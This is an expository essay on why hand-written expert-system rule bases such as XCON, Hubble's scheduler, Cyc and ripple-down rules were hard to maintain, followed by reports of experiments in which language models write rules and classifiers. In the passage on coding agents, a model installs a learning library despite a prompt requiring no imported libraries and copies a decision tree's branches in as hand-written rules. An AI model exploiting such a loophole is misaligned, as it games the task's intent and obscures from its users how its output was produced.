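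The order in which rules ran was also hard to see. In the toy rule base, the engine goes down the list. In the OPS languages, the engine uses built-in strategies to choose among all the rules whose conditions hold. R1 relied heavily on a strategy of choosing special cases. If two rules apply, and one uses all the facts the other uses plus some more, the engine picks the one that uses more.

In an invented example, a general rule puts a disk drive in the front of the cabinet, and an exception puts it in the back if the order also has a terminal interface. When both rules apply, the exception takes precedence because its conditions include the disk drive and the terminal interface, while the general rule's include only the disk drive.

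Now suppose a maintainer adds a condition to the general rule, so that it applies only when the order has a processor. The general rule now uses the drive and the processor, and the exception uses the drive and the terminal interface. Neither set of facts contains the other, so the preference for special cases no longer decides between the two rules. The engine falls back on another strategy and may put the drive in the front, even though the maintainer never edited the exception.

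Some of R1's rules also had nothing to do with computers. When McDermott's team rewrote R1 in 1980, it removed 100 rules that tested for finished goals and 50 that fetched data, which together made up a fifth of the program. Other rules, such as the one for the terminal multiplexer, mixed facts about the hardware with control over the order of the program's steps. An engineer who knew the hardware still had to understand that order to edit such a rule safely.

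McDermott reports that new maintainers needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. By Polit's account, the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, before it could maintain XCON alone. DEC later trained maintainers through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A coding agent can skip the language course but still has to find out why a particular rule is there.

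### Rewriting XCON in RIME

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it. Wright and colleagues say DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the company worked out ways to divide the rules into modules that let each maintainer specialise in part of the product range. Weng hopes this kind of division will let agents maintain larger programs.

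Yen and colleagues took the separation further in their own system, CLASP, where a rule's action is always a named operation, such as displaying a car's status. Separate pieces of code, called methods, describe how to carry out the operation in different situations, for example when a tyre is low or the brake fluid is running out. The operation specifies how to choose among the methods that apply. Displaying a car's status should run all of them, so that the driver sees every warning, but other operations might need only the most specific one. A maintainer can then read what a rule is for without reading how the program does it, and the order of preference among methods is written in the program. Yen and colleagues demonstrated these benefits on a simple example, so it is unclear how well they would hold for thousands of rules.

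Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME while DEC was still writing the new XCON, so they could judge only its potential to be easier to maintain. They could examine whether the language made a rule's purpose or order clearer, but they couldn't measure how many regressions the new program would have, or how long a change would take once the people who designed the modules had left.

Any rewrite might have helped, with or without RIME. In 1980, after about a year and a half of learning what the program needed to know, McDermott's team had eliminated 150 rules through simplification alone. McDermott concluded that building a rule base piece by piece tends to make it convoluted, and that rewriting it once most of the knowledge is known makes it much easier to understand. He also predicted that R1 would need more than one rewrite. To separate the effect of RIME from the effect of rewriting, DEC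 would have had to rewrite XCON in OPS5 as well, put both versions through the same product updates, and compare the results.

Soloway and colleagues' description of the old program deserves more trust than a forecast about the new one, but it isn't neutral. DEC had little reason to exaggerate the problems of its most famous AI system, but it was about to replace the system, which gave it some incentive to do so.

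### The Hubble rule base changes hands

The Hubble Space Telescope's ground staff faced the same problems after the designer of their rule base handed it over. Their program, written in OPS5, turned an astronomer's description of planned observations into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling. It went into operation in December 1985, before the telescope's launch. Eight months later, its main designer handed responsibility to a colleague with little previous experience of the project. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the program as one of very few rule-based expert systems to have reached daily use. If that was right, the published case histories come from an unusually successful minority.

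The designer had grouped the rules by task, with one file for each goal or subgoal. This helped a newcomer find examples to copy when adding a rule, and it narrowed the search when something went wrong. It helped less with predicting effects later in the program.

Rules in different places could depend on one another through shared facts. For example, one Hubble rule finds pairs of exposures that the telescope could take in parallel and records them as mergeable. Another rule deletes that record if the first exposure in the pair only serves to locate the target. Neither rule refers to the other, but a maintainer who changed how the program records mergeable pairs could break the second rule without editing it.

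Lindenmayer and colleagues propose to draw these connections as a network. An arrow runs from one rule to another if a fact that the first can create or delete might match one of the second's conditions. With n rules, and counting a rule's possible effect on itself, there can be at most n² arrows. Their measure of coupling is

coupling = number of arrows / n²

A value of 1 means any rule could interfere with any other. A low value means most changes have only local effects. This measure could serve as the unit that Weng's coupling complexity lacks.

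The toy rule base shows a weakness in this measure. An arrow runs from each rule to every rule, including itself, that checks something it changes. Before the Fan rule is added, the Controller rule has arrows to itself, the Power rule and the Approval rule. The Power rule has arrows to itself and the Approval rule, and the Approval rule has one to itself. That makes 6 of 9 possible arrows, or 67%.

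The Fan rule adds three arrows, to itself, the Power rule and the Approval rule, which brings the total to 9 out of a possible 16, or 56%. So the measured coupling fell, even though the same change broke order B.

The average number of arrows leaving each rule, which rose from 2 to 2.25, is a better guide to how much a maintainer has to consider. It equals the coupling ratio multiplied by n, so it grows with the rule base even if the ratio stays constant. At a coupling of 0.1%, changing a rule would directly reach about one other rule in a program of 850 rules and about six in a program of 6,200. Each of those may affect further rules.

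The network also shows only what might happen. An arrow can join two rules that would never interact on a real proposal, and the arrows do not show which rule the engine will choose when several apply. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool to draw the network, so they couldn't check whether highly connected rules caused more trouble. A coding agent could build such a tool quickly today, and the question could then be tested against the repair history of a large rule base.

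### AT&T's configurator, with similar churn and a different design

AT&T had a problem much like DEC's. It sold telephone switching and transmission equipment with so many options that one product had perhaps 100,000 possible configurations. Some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's, which changed by 40–50% a year. Wright and colleagues built a configurator called PROSE, which they designed knowing about XCON's maintenance costs.

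PROSE stores its product knowledge mainly as structured descriptions and doesn't use production rules like those in R1 to run the whole job. One description covers an equipment shelf that can carry up to 224 lines and has seven slots, which line cards and monitoring cards share. An attached constraint limits the number of line cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards. If an order has two monitoring cards, PROSE infers that at most five line cards will fit. Separate code keeps track of which subtask is under way and what the program should do next, so the constraint doesn't need to specify either.

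PROSE can therefore use the same constraint to design a new shelf and to check one that a customer has designed. When it loads descriptions, it also checks them against one another and reports contradictions, much as some programming languages reject a program that tries to multiply a name by a date. Wright and colleagues found that this caught many errors early and that changing a constraint usually affected only a small piece of code. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, they updated the descriptions and did not change the two layers of code above them. The new options became available to sales staff, engineers and customer service at once.

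Written as constraints, the toy cabinet program would require that the parts fit in ten slots, the power supplies cover the load, and every disk drive have a controller and a fan. For order B, it would report that no arrangement satisfies all the constraints, and it could list the ones in conflict. An author would find the problem more easily than with the rule-based version, which just stops. But the fan requirement would still be too broad, and someone who knew about overheating would have to correct it. A consistency check would also miss a wrong number that contradicts nothing, such as a shelf described as having six slots when it has seven.

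Since AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, PROSE is some evidence that a program's form affects how hard it is to keep up to date. But form wasn't the only difference between the two cases. AT&T's engineering drawings already listed which pieces of equipment customers could order, when, and in what quantities, whereas DEC had no single source for its component data. PROSE also had separate knowledge bases for separate products. Only 15% of the code in the first configurator was product knowledge. The rest was mostly conventional software, including the program that searched for a suitable configuration, and people had to maintain that too.

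Wright and colleagues describe their own system, PROSE, three years after its first release. They expect benefits such as fewer order errors and quicker updates, provided the system stays in use. They don't report the number of regressions or the hours spent per change, so the evidence for PROSE's advantage over XCON is its design and a few successful updates.

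## What hand-encoded knowledge cost, and which systems lasted

XCON was far larger than most expert systems. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses in the 1980s and found that the systems in daily use were relatively simple in form and scope. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) cites a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one developer. Few owners faced churn like DEC's. Many small systems still didn't last, which suggests that size wasn't the main reason expert systems failed.

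### Which systems survived

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on a subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 their owners had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving. The market as a whole had also disappointed investors, reaching roughly a tenth of the $4 billion forecast.

Gill found that the main causes were managerial. Users didn't accept the system, developers left, the company struggled to move from building the program to maintaining it, or its priorities changed. In many cases, a failure to meet technical or economic targets was not the cause.

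A coding agent could help with some of these problems, for example by taking over from a developer who had resigned, but it couldn't stop a company from changing its priorities. Managerial and technical causes also overlap. A company that drops a program because its developer left has a staffing problem, but the problem would be smaller if the program were easier for someone else to take over.

Published reports are more favorable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* counts 440 systems in use, many of which cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But people tend to publish when a system works, and few report later that they switched it off. Gill checked back later, so one third is a better estimate of survival. Even that may be too high for expert systems in general, because Nurminen and colleagues describe Gill's sample as systems initially reported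 as successes.

Expert systems needed more than accuracy to keep their users. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) found that long-term use was significantly related to how a system had changed its users' tasks. *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (O'Keefe and Preece) reports that users often tried to get around a system that imposed its own way of making a decision. General-purpose decision aids for executives did badly for this reason, and several companies that sold them went out of business.

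### Forty rules that nobody could change

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a program that worked well but still fell out of use. Mary Kay Cosmetics needed packaging that wouldn't discolour its products or let them leak. A team from marketing, chemistry, manufacturing and other departments chose each package in meetings over six weeks or more. Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype expert system for the company as a class project, then a working version with an $11,000 grant. One member of the team had expected the system to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40.

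The program shortened the process by about four weeks, and nobody reported a packaging flaw in any product developed with it. The team stopped meeting to choose packages and met only to approve the program's choices. When the program later needed new rules, nobody at the company knew how to add them. Mary Kay hadn't trained a maintainer, its IT department had taken little or no part in the project, and the director who championed the program had left. The team went back to choosing packages in meetings.

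Two of the three authors worked at the university whose students built the program, so they had some reason to blame the company rather than the software. Still, this case fits Weng's argument about maintenance well. The team knew it needed more rules and lacked only someone who could write them. A coding agent could have written them in minutes, though someone at Mary Kay would still have had to check that they recommended safe packages.

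Nokia's experience is less encouraging. Its research centre began eight expert systems between 1986 and 1990, and Nurminen and colleagues, who helped develop them, reviewed them more than a decade later. One, RFT, was meant to collect experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits so that beginners could use them. The developers found a prototype relatively easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. RFT's graphical interface was still in use in another company's product in 2002, but its automated design had never caught on. Users of Nokia's project planner likewise preferred to move tasks around by hand, although the program could schedule them automatically. Counting the surviving systems can therefore overstate how much hand-encoded knowledge survived.

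MATIAS, which analysed applications for Finnish farm loans, had the largest rule base of the eight. Most of its knowledge came from documents about loan policy and regulations, so its developers had less need to extract tacit knowledge from experts. They still needed a few thousand if-then rules to encode the documents, and these were hard to check and maintain. Coding agents are good at turning documents into code, but MATIAS suggests that checking and maintaining that code would still be difficult.

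Nurminen and colleagues conclude that if-then rule bases are harder to maintain than most other ways of storing knowledge, and that they suit regulations better than engineering. Only three of the eight systems provided evidence on whether rules suited the task, though the evidence from all three was consistent. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) had given related advice in *Expert Systems* that programming knowledge directly in the language Lisp was appropriate when the knowledge base was small and didn't need to change very often.

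Nokia's developers also had to decide how much of a job each program should attempt. A narrow program can outperform an average expert on its part of the job, but a new technology may move the work outside that part. A broader program that produces rough drafts is less likely to become useless when the technology changes, because an expert fills the gaps. Six of Nokia's eight systems were broad. One of them, CabCon, configured cables, but it never got beyond limited use. Its rules couldn't generate enough of the structures customers needed, and engineers found its proposals clumsy to correct because it had no graphical interface.

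Banks coped with brittleness in another way, by leaving the hard loan applications to experts. O'Keefe and Preece list loan approval among the most successful uses of expert systems. The program decides the easy applications, which may be 80% of the total, and passes on the rest. This works only if the program can identify the easy cases, and McCarthy had complained that expert systems usually couldn't detect their own limitations.

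### Cyc's bet on common sense

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues proposed to reduce brittleness by giving programs more knowledge. People who meet a problem outside their speciality fall back on general knowledge of the world, which an expert system lacks. The toy cabinet program, for instance, would accept a disk drive that weighed four tonnes, because none of its rules mentions weight. Their Cyc system was to contain the general knowledge that nearly everyone has and that specialists therefore never think to write down. Other programs could use it when their own rules didn't cover a problem.

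In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had taken about a person-century of effort and that its developers had entered roughly a million assertions by hand. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person-century is 200,000 hours, or about 12 minutes per assertion. Each assertion took fairly little time, but Cyc needed a great many of them, and nobody knew how many would be enough.

Cyc also needed a way to stop a million assertions from contradicting one another, so its developers sorted them into "microtheories", each of which holds the assumptions for one context. A cookery microtheory can treat a tomato as a vegetable while a botanical one treats it as a fruit. This modularity lets developers add an assumption in one context without changing Cyc's conclusions in another.

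The number of assertions in Cyc measures the work that went into it, not how well it handles the unexpected. A fair test would give Cyc and some competitors the same unfamiliar problems, which is close to what Project Halo did.

### Three teams and 70 pages of chemistry

Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers. In 2002 it launched a six-month pilot to find out how far existing technology could go. It paid three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a college-level chemistry textbook. One team came from Cycorp, which develops Cyc, and another from the German company Ontoprise. The research institute SRI International led the third, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

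The teams had 50 sample questions and four months to write their programs. Vulcan then locked the programs on its own computers and released an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement tests, which American school students take for college credit. The programs couldn't read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into formal languages. A committee checked that the translations didn't contain hints. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

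| Team | Knowledge in its program | Multiple-choice answers correct | Time to finish the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | About 150 laws and 65 terms, plus a library of general concepts | About 70% | 5 hours |
| Ontoprise | 345 axioms and 138 rules for writing explanations | About 70% | 2 hours |
| Cycorp | 1,000 new concepts added to about 14,000 from Cyc | Just over 50% | Over 12 hours |

Most of the professors gave the programs more than 40% for correctness on the whole exam. That is comparable to an Advanced Placement score of 3 out of 5, which is close to the human average of 2.82 and enough for credit at some universities. The comparison assumes that the programs would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus, which nobody had encoded. The Knowledge Systems Group at UT-Austin reports in *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* that all three professors ranked its team's program first,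 but concedes that the systems would need substantial improvement to reach an expert's level.

Vulcan and the teams estimated that the work cost each team around $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. For Ontoprise's 483 axioms and explanation rules, $700,000 comes to about $1,450 each, although that money also had to cover testing and exam preparation. Everyone involved agreed that the cost would have to fall significantly before a Digital Aristotle was viable.

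Cycorp's knowledge base was about 100 times as large as either of the others, but the team couldn't show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. SRI's program did markedly better than Cycorp's on a part of the exam that went slightly beyond the syllabus and called for a little common sense. The extra knowledge also slowed Cycorp's program down. When all three teams improved their programs after the exam and ran them again, Ontoprise's finished in nine minutes, while Cycorp's took about 27 hours.

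This result counts against Cyc, but not decisively. Vulcan had chosen chemistry partly because the chapters were fairly self-contained, which made general knowledge less useful. Cycorp's program also lost marks on multiple-choice questions by sometimes giving more than one letter, and it did slightly better than the others on the detailed questions, most of which required calculation. But Cyc was supposed to help specialised programs with questions their developers hadn't foreseen, and it apparently didn't do that in this exam.

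### Why the chemistry programs failed

Ontoprise's engineers needed Vulcan's sample questions as well as the text to find out what they had left out of their knowledge base or encoded badly. They wrote the first version without looking at the questions, and it could handle only about 30% of them. They revised it until it handled about 70%.

Many of the mistakes came from people who didn't know enough chemistry. They encoded something incorrectly, missed an assumption that a chemist would make, or chose the wrong level of abstraction. SRI's team avoided some of these mistakes by having four chemists condense the 70 pages into a 35-page list of laws and terms before the engineers encoded it. The other two teams later said they would also use chemists if they did the project again. A coding agent that already knows chemistry might have avoided many of the mistakes and would certainly have cost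 less than $10,000 a page.

Five questions defeated all three programs badly. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the answer was acceptable. The usual shortcut for a weak acid takes the square root of its acid constant times its concentration:

[H⁺] = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This gives a pH of about 7.4, which is slightly alkaline. A chemist sees at once that this is wrong, because adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, which outnumber those from the phenol in such a weak solution. To answer the question, a program would need to detect when its formula stops working. None of the three could explain the problem.

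More chemical facts wouldn't necessarily fix this kind of brittleness. Another of the five questions asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. All three programs contained the relevant knowledge but lacked a method for comparing the two uses. They encoded what chemists know about compounds, but much less of what they know about the methods and notation of chemistry.

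The explanations scored lower than the answers, even though each program could record every step of its reasoning. Cycorp's program generated its English automatically from those records, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found a mistake in them but complained that the important chemistry was buried among trivial steps, and a single arithmetic exercise could fill most of an explanation. SRI's explanations did best because its engineers had specified by hand which steps to show and how to word them.

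So a complete and accurate record of how a program reached its answer was close to useless to these readers. Menzies, in a survey of research on maintaining knowledge bases, criticises the related assumption that flaws in knowledge will be obvious and quick to fix once people express it at a high enough level. Vulcan planned to have scientists write and correct the knowledge themselves in the next phase, which would make this assumption matter even more.

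### Corrections that affect only one rule

Developers of medical expert systems in Sydney found a way for specialists to maintain rules with much less effort. They had started with a conventional rule base, Garvan-ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute from the mid-1980s. They reported that experts accepted about 96% of its interpretations when it went into routine use and more than 99% about four years later. The rule base roughly doubled in size over that period to gain those last few percentage points.

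The developers noticed that experts seldom gave a general account of how they reached a conclusion. Experts instead explained why it was better than the alternative at hand, so their explanation changed with the alternative. An engineer who turned such an explanation into a general rule was likely to break something else. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, contrasts the resulting method with older approaches, which relied on extensive initial analysis to produce a complete model and made little provision for maintenance.

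In the new method, called ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a mistake by adding an exception to the rule that caused it. Suppose a program has one rule about thyroid tests. If a patient's blood contains a lot of thyroid hormone and little TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, the program reports an overactive thyroid. A pathologist wrote this rule for patient A, who is 34 and takes no medication, and the program stored the case with the rule.

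1. Patient B has the same test results but is 61 and takes thyroxine, a thyroid hormone in tablet form. The program reports an overactive thyroid.
2. The pathologist rejects the report, because the likely cause is too high a dose of thyroxine, and enters a comment to that effect.
3. The program compares patient B with the stored case of patient A and lists the differences, which are age and thyroxine.
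4. The pathologist chooses thyroxine. The program attaches an exception to the original rule: if the patient takes thyroxine, report that the dose may be too high.
5. The program confirms that patient A still gets the original report, and stores patient B's case with the exception.

The program considers the exception only after the original rule has applied, so the exception can't affect a patient with an underactive thyroid or a report on kidney function. The pathologist doesn't need to know the rules for those cases, however many there are. A DEC maintainer changing a rule in XCON couldn't be sure that the change would leave other cases unaffected.

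The developers used this method in PEIRS, which interpreted thyroid tests, blood gases and other chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. In nine months it acquired over 950 rules, or about five every working day. A staff pathologist with no programming skills did all the maintenance as part of ordinary duties. The developers put the average at about three minutes per rule, so the work would have taken around 15 minutes a day, which *Ripple down rules* calls a "minor daily task" for the expert.

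Members of the group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to pathology laboratories. In 2006 its developers published records from one laboratory that had added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months, or about 550 a month, while its programs interpreted over six million cases. Despite that pace, each rule took a little over a minute to add on average, less than in PEIRS. In a rule base like XCON's, corrections would be expected to take longer as the rules multiplied.

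These figures come from people who were promoting the method, and better software may account for some of the speed. The laboratory also divided its rules among many knowledge bases, so no single program contained all 16,000. The minutes cover only the time spent adding rules, not the time pathologists spent reading reports to find mistakes. Even so, a pathologist could fix a mistake in a minute or two without the long training that DEC's maintainers needed.

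### What made the corrections cheap

Pathology suits this method unusually well. A specialist was already responsible for the reports and could see mistakes as they happened, so collecting feedback took almost no extra work. The test results were already in the laboratory's computer, although connecting the software to it was often a major part of installation. The specialist also compared two real patients, which is much easier than describing the whole of thyroid medicine to an engineer.

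The program's conclusions also don't change the facts it reasons about, since adding a comment to a report doesn't alter the patient's hormone levels. In the toy cabinet example, each added part changed the facts, so an exception attached to one rule could still have broken order B. The pathology records are therefore weak evidence that the method would have worked for XCON.

Stored cases also don't guarantee that a correction is right. In the example, the pathologist could have chosen age instead of thyroxine. An exception for patients over 60 would also have separated patient B from patient A and passed the check. The program would then have given the wrong comment to every older patient whose thyroid really was overactive, until a pathologist noticed. Laboratories could choose how closely to check the reports, and the less they checked, the longer such a mistake could last. PEIRS was as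 brittle as any other rule base on unfamiliar cases, but a specialist was on hand to catch its errors.

The main drawback of keeping corrections local is repetition. Suppose the program has a second rule, which reports a mildly overactive thyroid when thyroid hormone is normal and TSH is low. Patient C has these results and also takes thyroxine. The exception about thyroxine belongs to the first rule, so the pathologist has to write it again under the second. Some of the 16,000 rules were presumably repeats of this kind, so the number of rules overstates how much knowledge the programs contained. Repetition also makes a program harder to read, since anyone who wants to know how it handles patients on thyroxine has to look in many places.

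A maintainer or coding agent could replace the two exceptions with one shorter, general rule, which reports that the dose may be too high if a patient takes thyroxine and has low TSH. This rule seems medically sound, but it can give the wrong answer for patients with damage to the pituitary gland, which makes TSH. Their TSH can be low even when they have too little thyroid hormone. In that case the thyroxine dose is probably too low, but the new rule would report that it may be too high. The two original exceptions could not make this mistake, because neither of the rules above them applies when thyroid hormone is low.

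## Experiments in which agents write small rule sets and classifiers

In the Sydney pathology systems, a specialist spotted each mistake and wrote an exception for it. Kumar and colleagues' system, CLIPPER, also adds one rule at a time in response to mistakes, but labelled examples reveal the mistakes and a language model writes the rules. They adapted it from SLIPPER, a 1999 program that finds rules by searching systematically through possible conditions. CLIPPER keeps most of SLIPPER but replaces the search with a language model, so comparing the two shows what the model contributes.

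### How CLIPPER builds a classifier

CLIPPER needs examples with known answers, such as a table of people who do or don't earn more than $50,000 a year. The high earners are the positives and everyone else is a negative. Each example has a weight that determines how much it counts, and the classifier begins with only a default score, which leans towards the more common answer. A harness, meaning ordinary code that runs the model, then repeats five steps:

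1. The harness draws up to 100 examples, favouring those with more weight, and shows them to the model with their answers.
2. The model writes one rule, a short Python function listing the conditions that a case must meet.
3. The harness runs the rule on all the training examples, including those the model didn't see, and gives the rule a weight.
4. If the rule separates the two classes better than the default score does, the harness keeps it. If not, the harness drops the rule and adjusts the default.
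5. The harness reweights the examples so that mistakes count for more in the next round.

A rule's weight, α, depends on how much positive weight it covers, p, and how much negative weight, q. The weights of all n examples add up to 1, and the formula is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

The small number ε prevents a rule that covers no negatives from getting an infinite weight. Suppose there are 250 examples and a rule has p = 0.30 and q = 0.05. Then ε is 0.002, and α is half the natural logarithm of 0.302/0.052, or about 0.88. The harness multiplies the weight of each covered negative by e^0.88, or about 2.4, and divides the weight of each covered positive by the same number. The covered positives now have a total weight of about 0.12, and so do the covered negatives. The same rule would be useless in the next round, so the model has to find a different one.

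To classify a person, the program adds the default score to the weights of the rules that apply, and predicts a high income if the total is above zero. About 24% of people in the income data are high earners, which gives a starting default of about −0.57. Someone who matched only the rule above would score 0.31, so the program would predict a high income. A reader can check this by hand, because rules that don't apply add nothing.

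In one run on the income data, the model had a tool that reports p and q for any condition. The model tried four candidates and returned a rule for married people aged 30 or over who have at least a bachelor's degree and work at least 40 hours a week. A reader can see at once that the rule depends on marital status and can object to that.

The model chose the marriage rule over another candidate, capital gains above $7,000, which covered no negatives. The marriage rule is sensible and covered more positives, in line with the prompt's instruction to find a large group of them. But a search that compared the two rules on √p − √q, the measure that SLIPPER's search roughly maximises, would have chosen the capital-gains rule, which scored 0.32 against 0.25.

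### Accuracy on tables, text and patient notes

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight tables, with tasks such as predicting re-offending, loan repayment and whether water is safe to drink. They mostly used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. When both methods could see only 100 examples per rule, CLIPPER had a lower average error than SLIPPER at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%.

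When SLIPPER searched all the training data, as it normally does, CLIPPER beat it only on training sets of up to about 500 examples. CLIPPER did better when the harness added hints to the prompt, listing the best single condition that SLIPPER's search had found for each column. With hints, CLIPPER beat the full search at eight of the nine sizes. Its strongest version on tables therefore combines a language model with the older SLIPPER method.

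A classifier can also have a low average error and still be useless. About 4.9% of the patients in the stroke data had a stroke, so a program that never predicts one is wrong 4.9% of the time. No version of CLIPPER had an error below 4.9% at any training size, and neither did SLIPPER.

CLIPPER had a much larger advantage on text. Kumar and colleagues used two collections of spam and three of product, film and restaurant reviews. Given 750 training examples and the same word lists, CLIPPER averaged 16.4% error and SLIPPER 26.0%. CLIPPER's average fell to 14.8% when it could read the original text and write patterns for phrases. Its error was 2.0% on text-message spam but 24.8% on film reviews, where always giving the same answer would be wrong half the time. To guard against memorised answers, they also used economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. CLIPPER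 had 6.9% error on these and SLIPPER 8.4%.

The model can also write rules that return a value, such as a patient's age or sodium level. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of value in patient notes. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of requested values that the program finds. CLIPPER's Python rules scored 93.7, close to the 95.3 scored by patterns the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model. Each kind of value typically took six rules and about 80 lines of code, or roughly 800 lines for all ten.

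Most of the classifiers for tables stayed short as the data grew. Without hints or tools, the average rule set had 8.0 rules at 250 examples and 9.6 at 2,000. With both hints and tools, the average at 2,000 examples was 17.4 rules, and the largest set had 74. A learning run cost about $0.04.

These comparisons are all with other readable classifiers, so they don't measure how much accuracy someone would lose by giving up a trained network.

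### What the column names contribute

CLIPPER's model contains some information about incomes and education before it is given any data. To measure how much this helps, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes. "Education" might become "a05", while the numbers in the column stayed the same. With 250 examples, average error across the eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

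The increase is small, but so was CLIPPER's lead. SLIPPER, which makes no use of what the names mean, had an error of 23.1% on the same tables, so CLIPPER did worse than SLIPPER once the names were removed. The effect varied widely across tables. Error rose by 3.3 percentage points on water safety and 2.7 on customers leaving a phone company, but hardly changed on loan repayment. It fell by 2.2 points on predicting who goes to college. The names may have led the model to worse predictions there, although the difference is only about twice its standard error.

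Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, found a similar effect when language models classified table rows directly. Removing the column names and the task description substantially reduced accuracy on diabetes and spam data. In both experiments, masking also makes it harder for a model to recognise a public dataset from its training, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from memory of the benchmark rather than general knowledge.

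### What changes as the data grow

Putting more examples in the prompt didn't help. On ten other tables, which Kumar and colleagues used to develop the system, average error was 20.5% with 100 examples, 20.8% with 200 and 20.9% with 400. The model made counting mistakes on long samples, which may partly explain this. CLIPPER therefore leaves the counting to ordinary code.

They also asked the same model for a complete classifier in one go, with the same limit of 100 examples and the same tools. These are the average errors on the seven larger tables:

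| Training examples | CLIPPER, one rule at a time | Whole classifier at once | SLIPPER, searching all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

The classifiers written in one go were 0.6 points behind CLIPPER at 100 examples and 2.0 points behind at 2,000. Part of the gap may come from the harness, which applied its acceptance test to the whole program and used the default answer for every case if the program failed. But Qiu and colleagues also found that language models write single rules better than whole paths through a decision tree, so they too ask the models for separate rules and assemble them with ordinary code.

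As the number of examples rose from 100 to 2,000, CLIPPER's error fell by 2.6 points and SLIPPER's by 4.9. At 2,000 examples, SLIPPER's full search had an error 0.3 points lower than even CLIPPER with hints. Background knowledge seems to help most when data are scarce, while a systematic search improves more as examples are added.

The same thing happened on a harder text task, choosing which of 55 medical calculators to use for a patient note. With about 900 training notes, CLIPPER chose correctly 26.6% of the time and SLIPPER 24.2%. With 3,302 notes, SLIPPER chose correctly 30.9% of the time and CLIPPER 28.5%, even though SLIPPER's input was only a list of the words in each note and CLIPPER had access to the full text.

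### Agents that ran a search instead

Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which could look at all 250 training examples and run any code. The agents often wrote search algorithms and used the results instead of working out rules by hand. The prompt required a short series of if-then rules with no imported libraries, but it didn't forbid running an existing learning algorithm in a separate script. OpenAI's Sol model installed a machine-learning library in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree on the loan data and copied the tree's branches into its program as if-then rules.

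Sol's programs were most accurate when it could choose and run conventional learning methods. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs and forbade this, Sol's average error on the seven larger tables rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. CLIPPER, running a much cheaper model, had an average error of 23.5% on the same training data. The ban made sense for an experiment on how well models write rules, but someone who just wants an accurate, readable program has no reason to impose it.

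A copied decision tree is still interpretable by construction, but the only justification for a threshold in it may be that it fitted 250 examples. A reader can't tell from the finished rules whether the agent chose a threshold using knowledge about loans or copied it from a search algorithm's output.

### Twenty-two rules for anonymising court decisions

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) compares its rules with trained networks. The system writes text patterns, tests them on examples it has set aside, groups the failures by type and asks a language model for a patch. It accepts a patch only if accuracy on those examples doesn't fall or a larger share of the matches is correct.

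The main task was to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights so that someone could remove it before publication. The system wrote 22 rules in about 12 minutes. On 127 test documents, the rules found 72% of the identifying passages, while a Longformer, a neural network trained for this task, found 92%. The rules therefore missed more than three times as many. They found 83% of direct identifiers, such as names, but this still leaves about one in six in the text, too many for the documents to be anonymous. The comparison somewhat favours the network, which was trained on 1,013 full documents, whereas the system wrote the rules from 1,000 short extracts. The rules also found fewer identifying passages than a general-purpose network not adapted to the task, but they raised far fewer false alarms.

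The rules worked better on information with a regular form. In one set of runs, the model's first attempt had an F1 score of 74.2 for dates, quantities and case numbers, but only 7.4 for people, places, organisations and other types that depend on meaning. Patching without the acceptance test lowered the first score to 63.2 and raised the second to 38.2, because the model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen. Patching with the test raised the scores to 83.5 and 44.4, with 36 rules.

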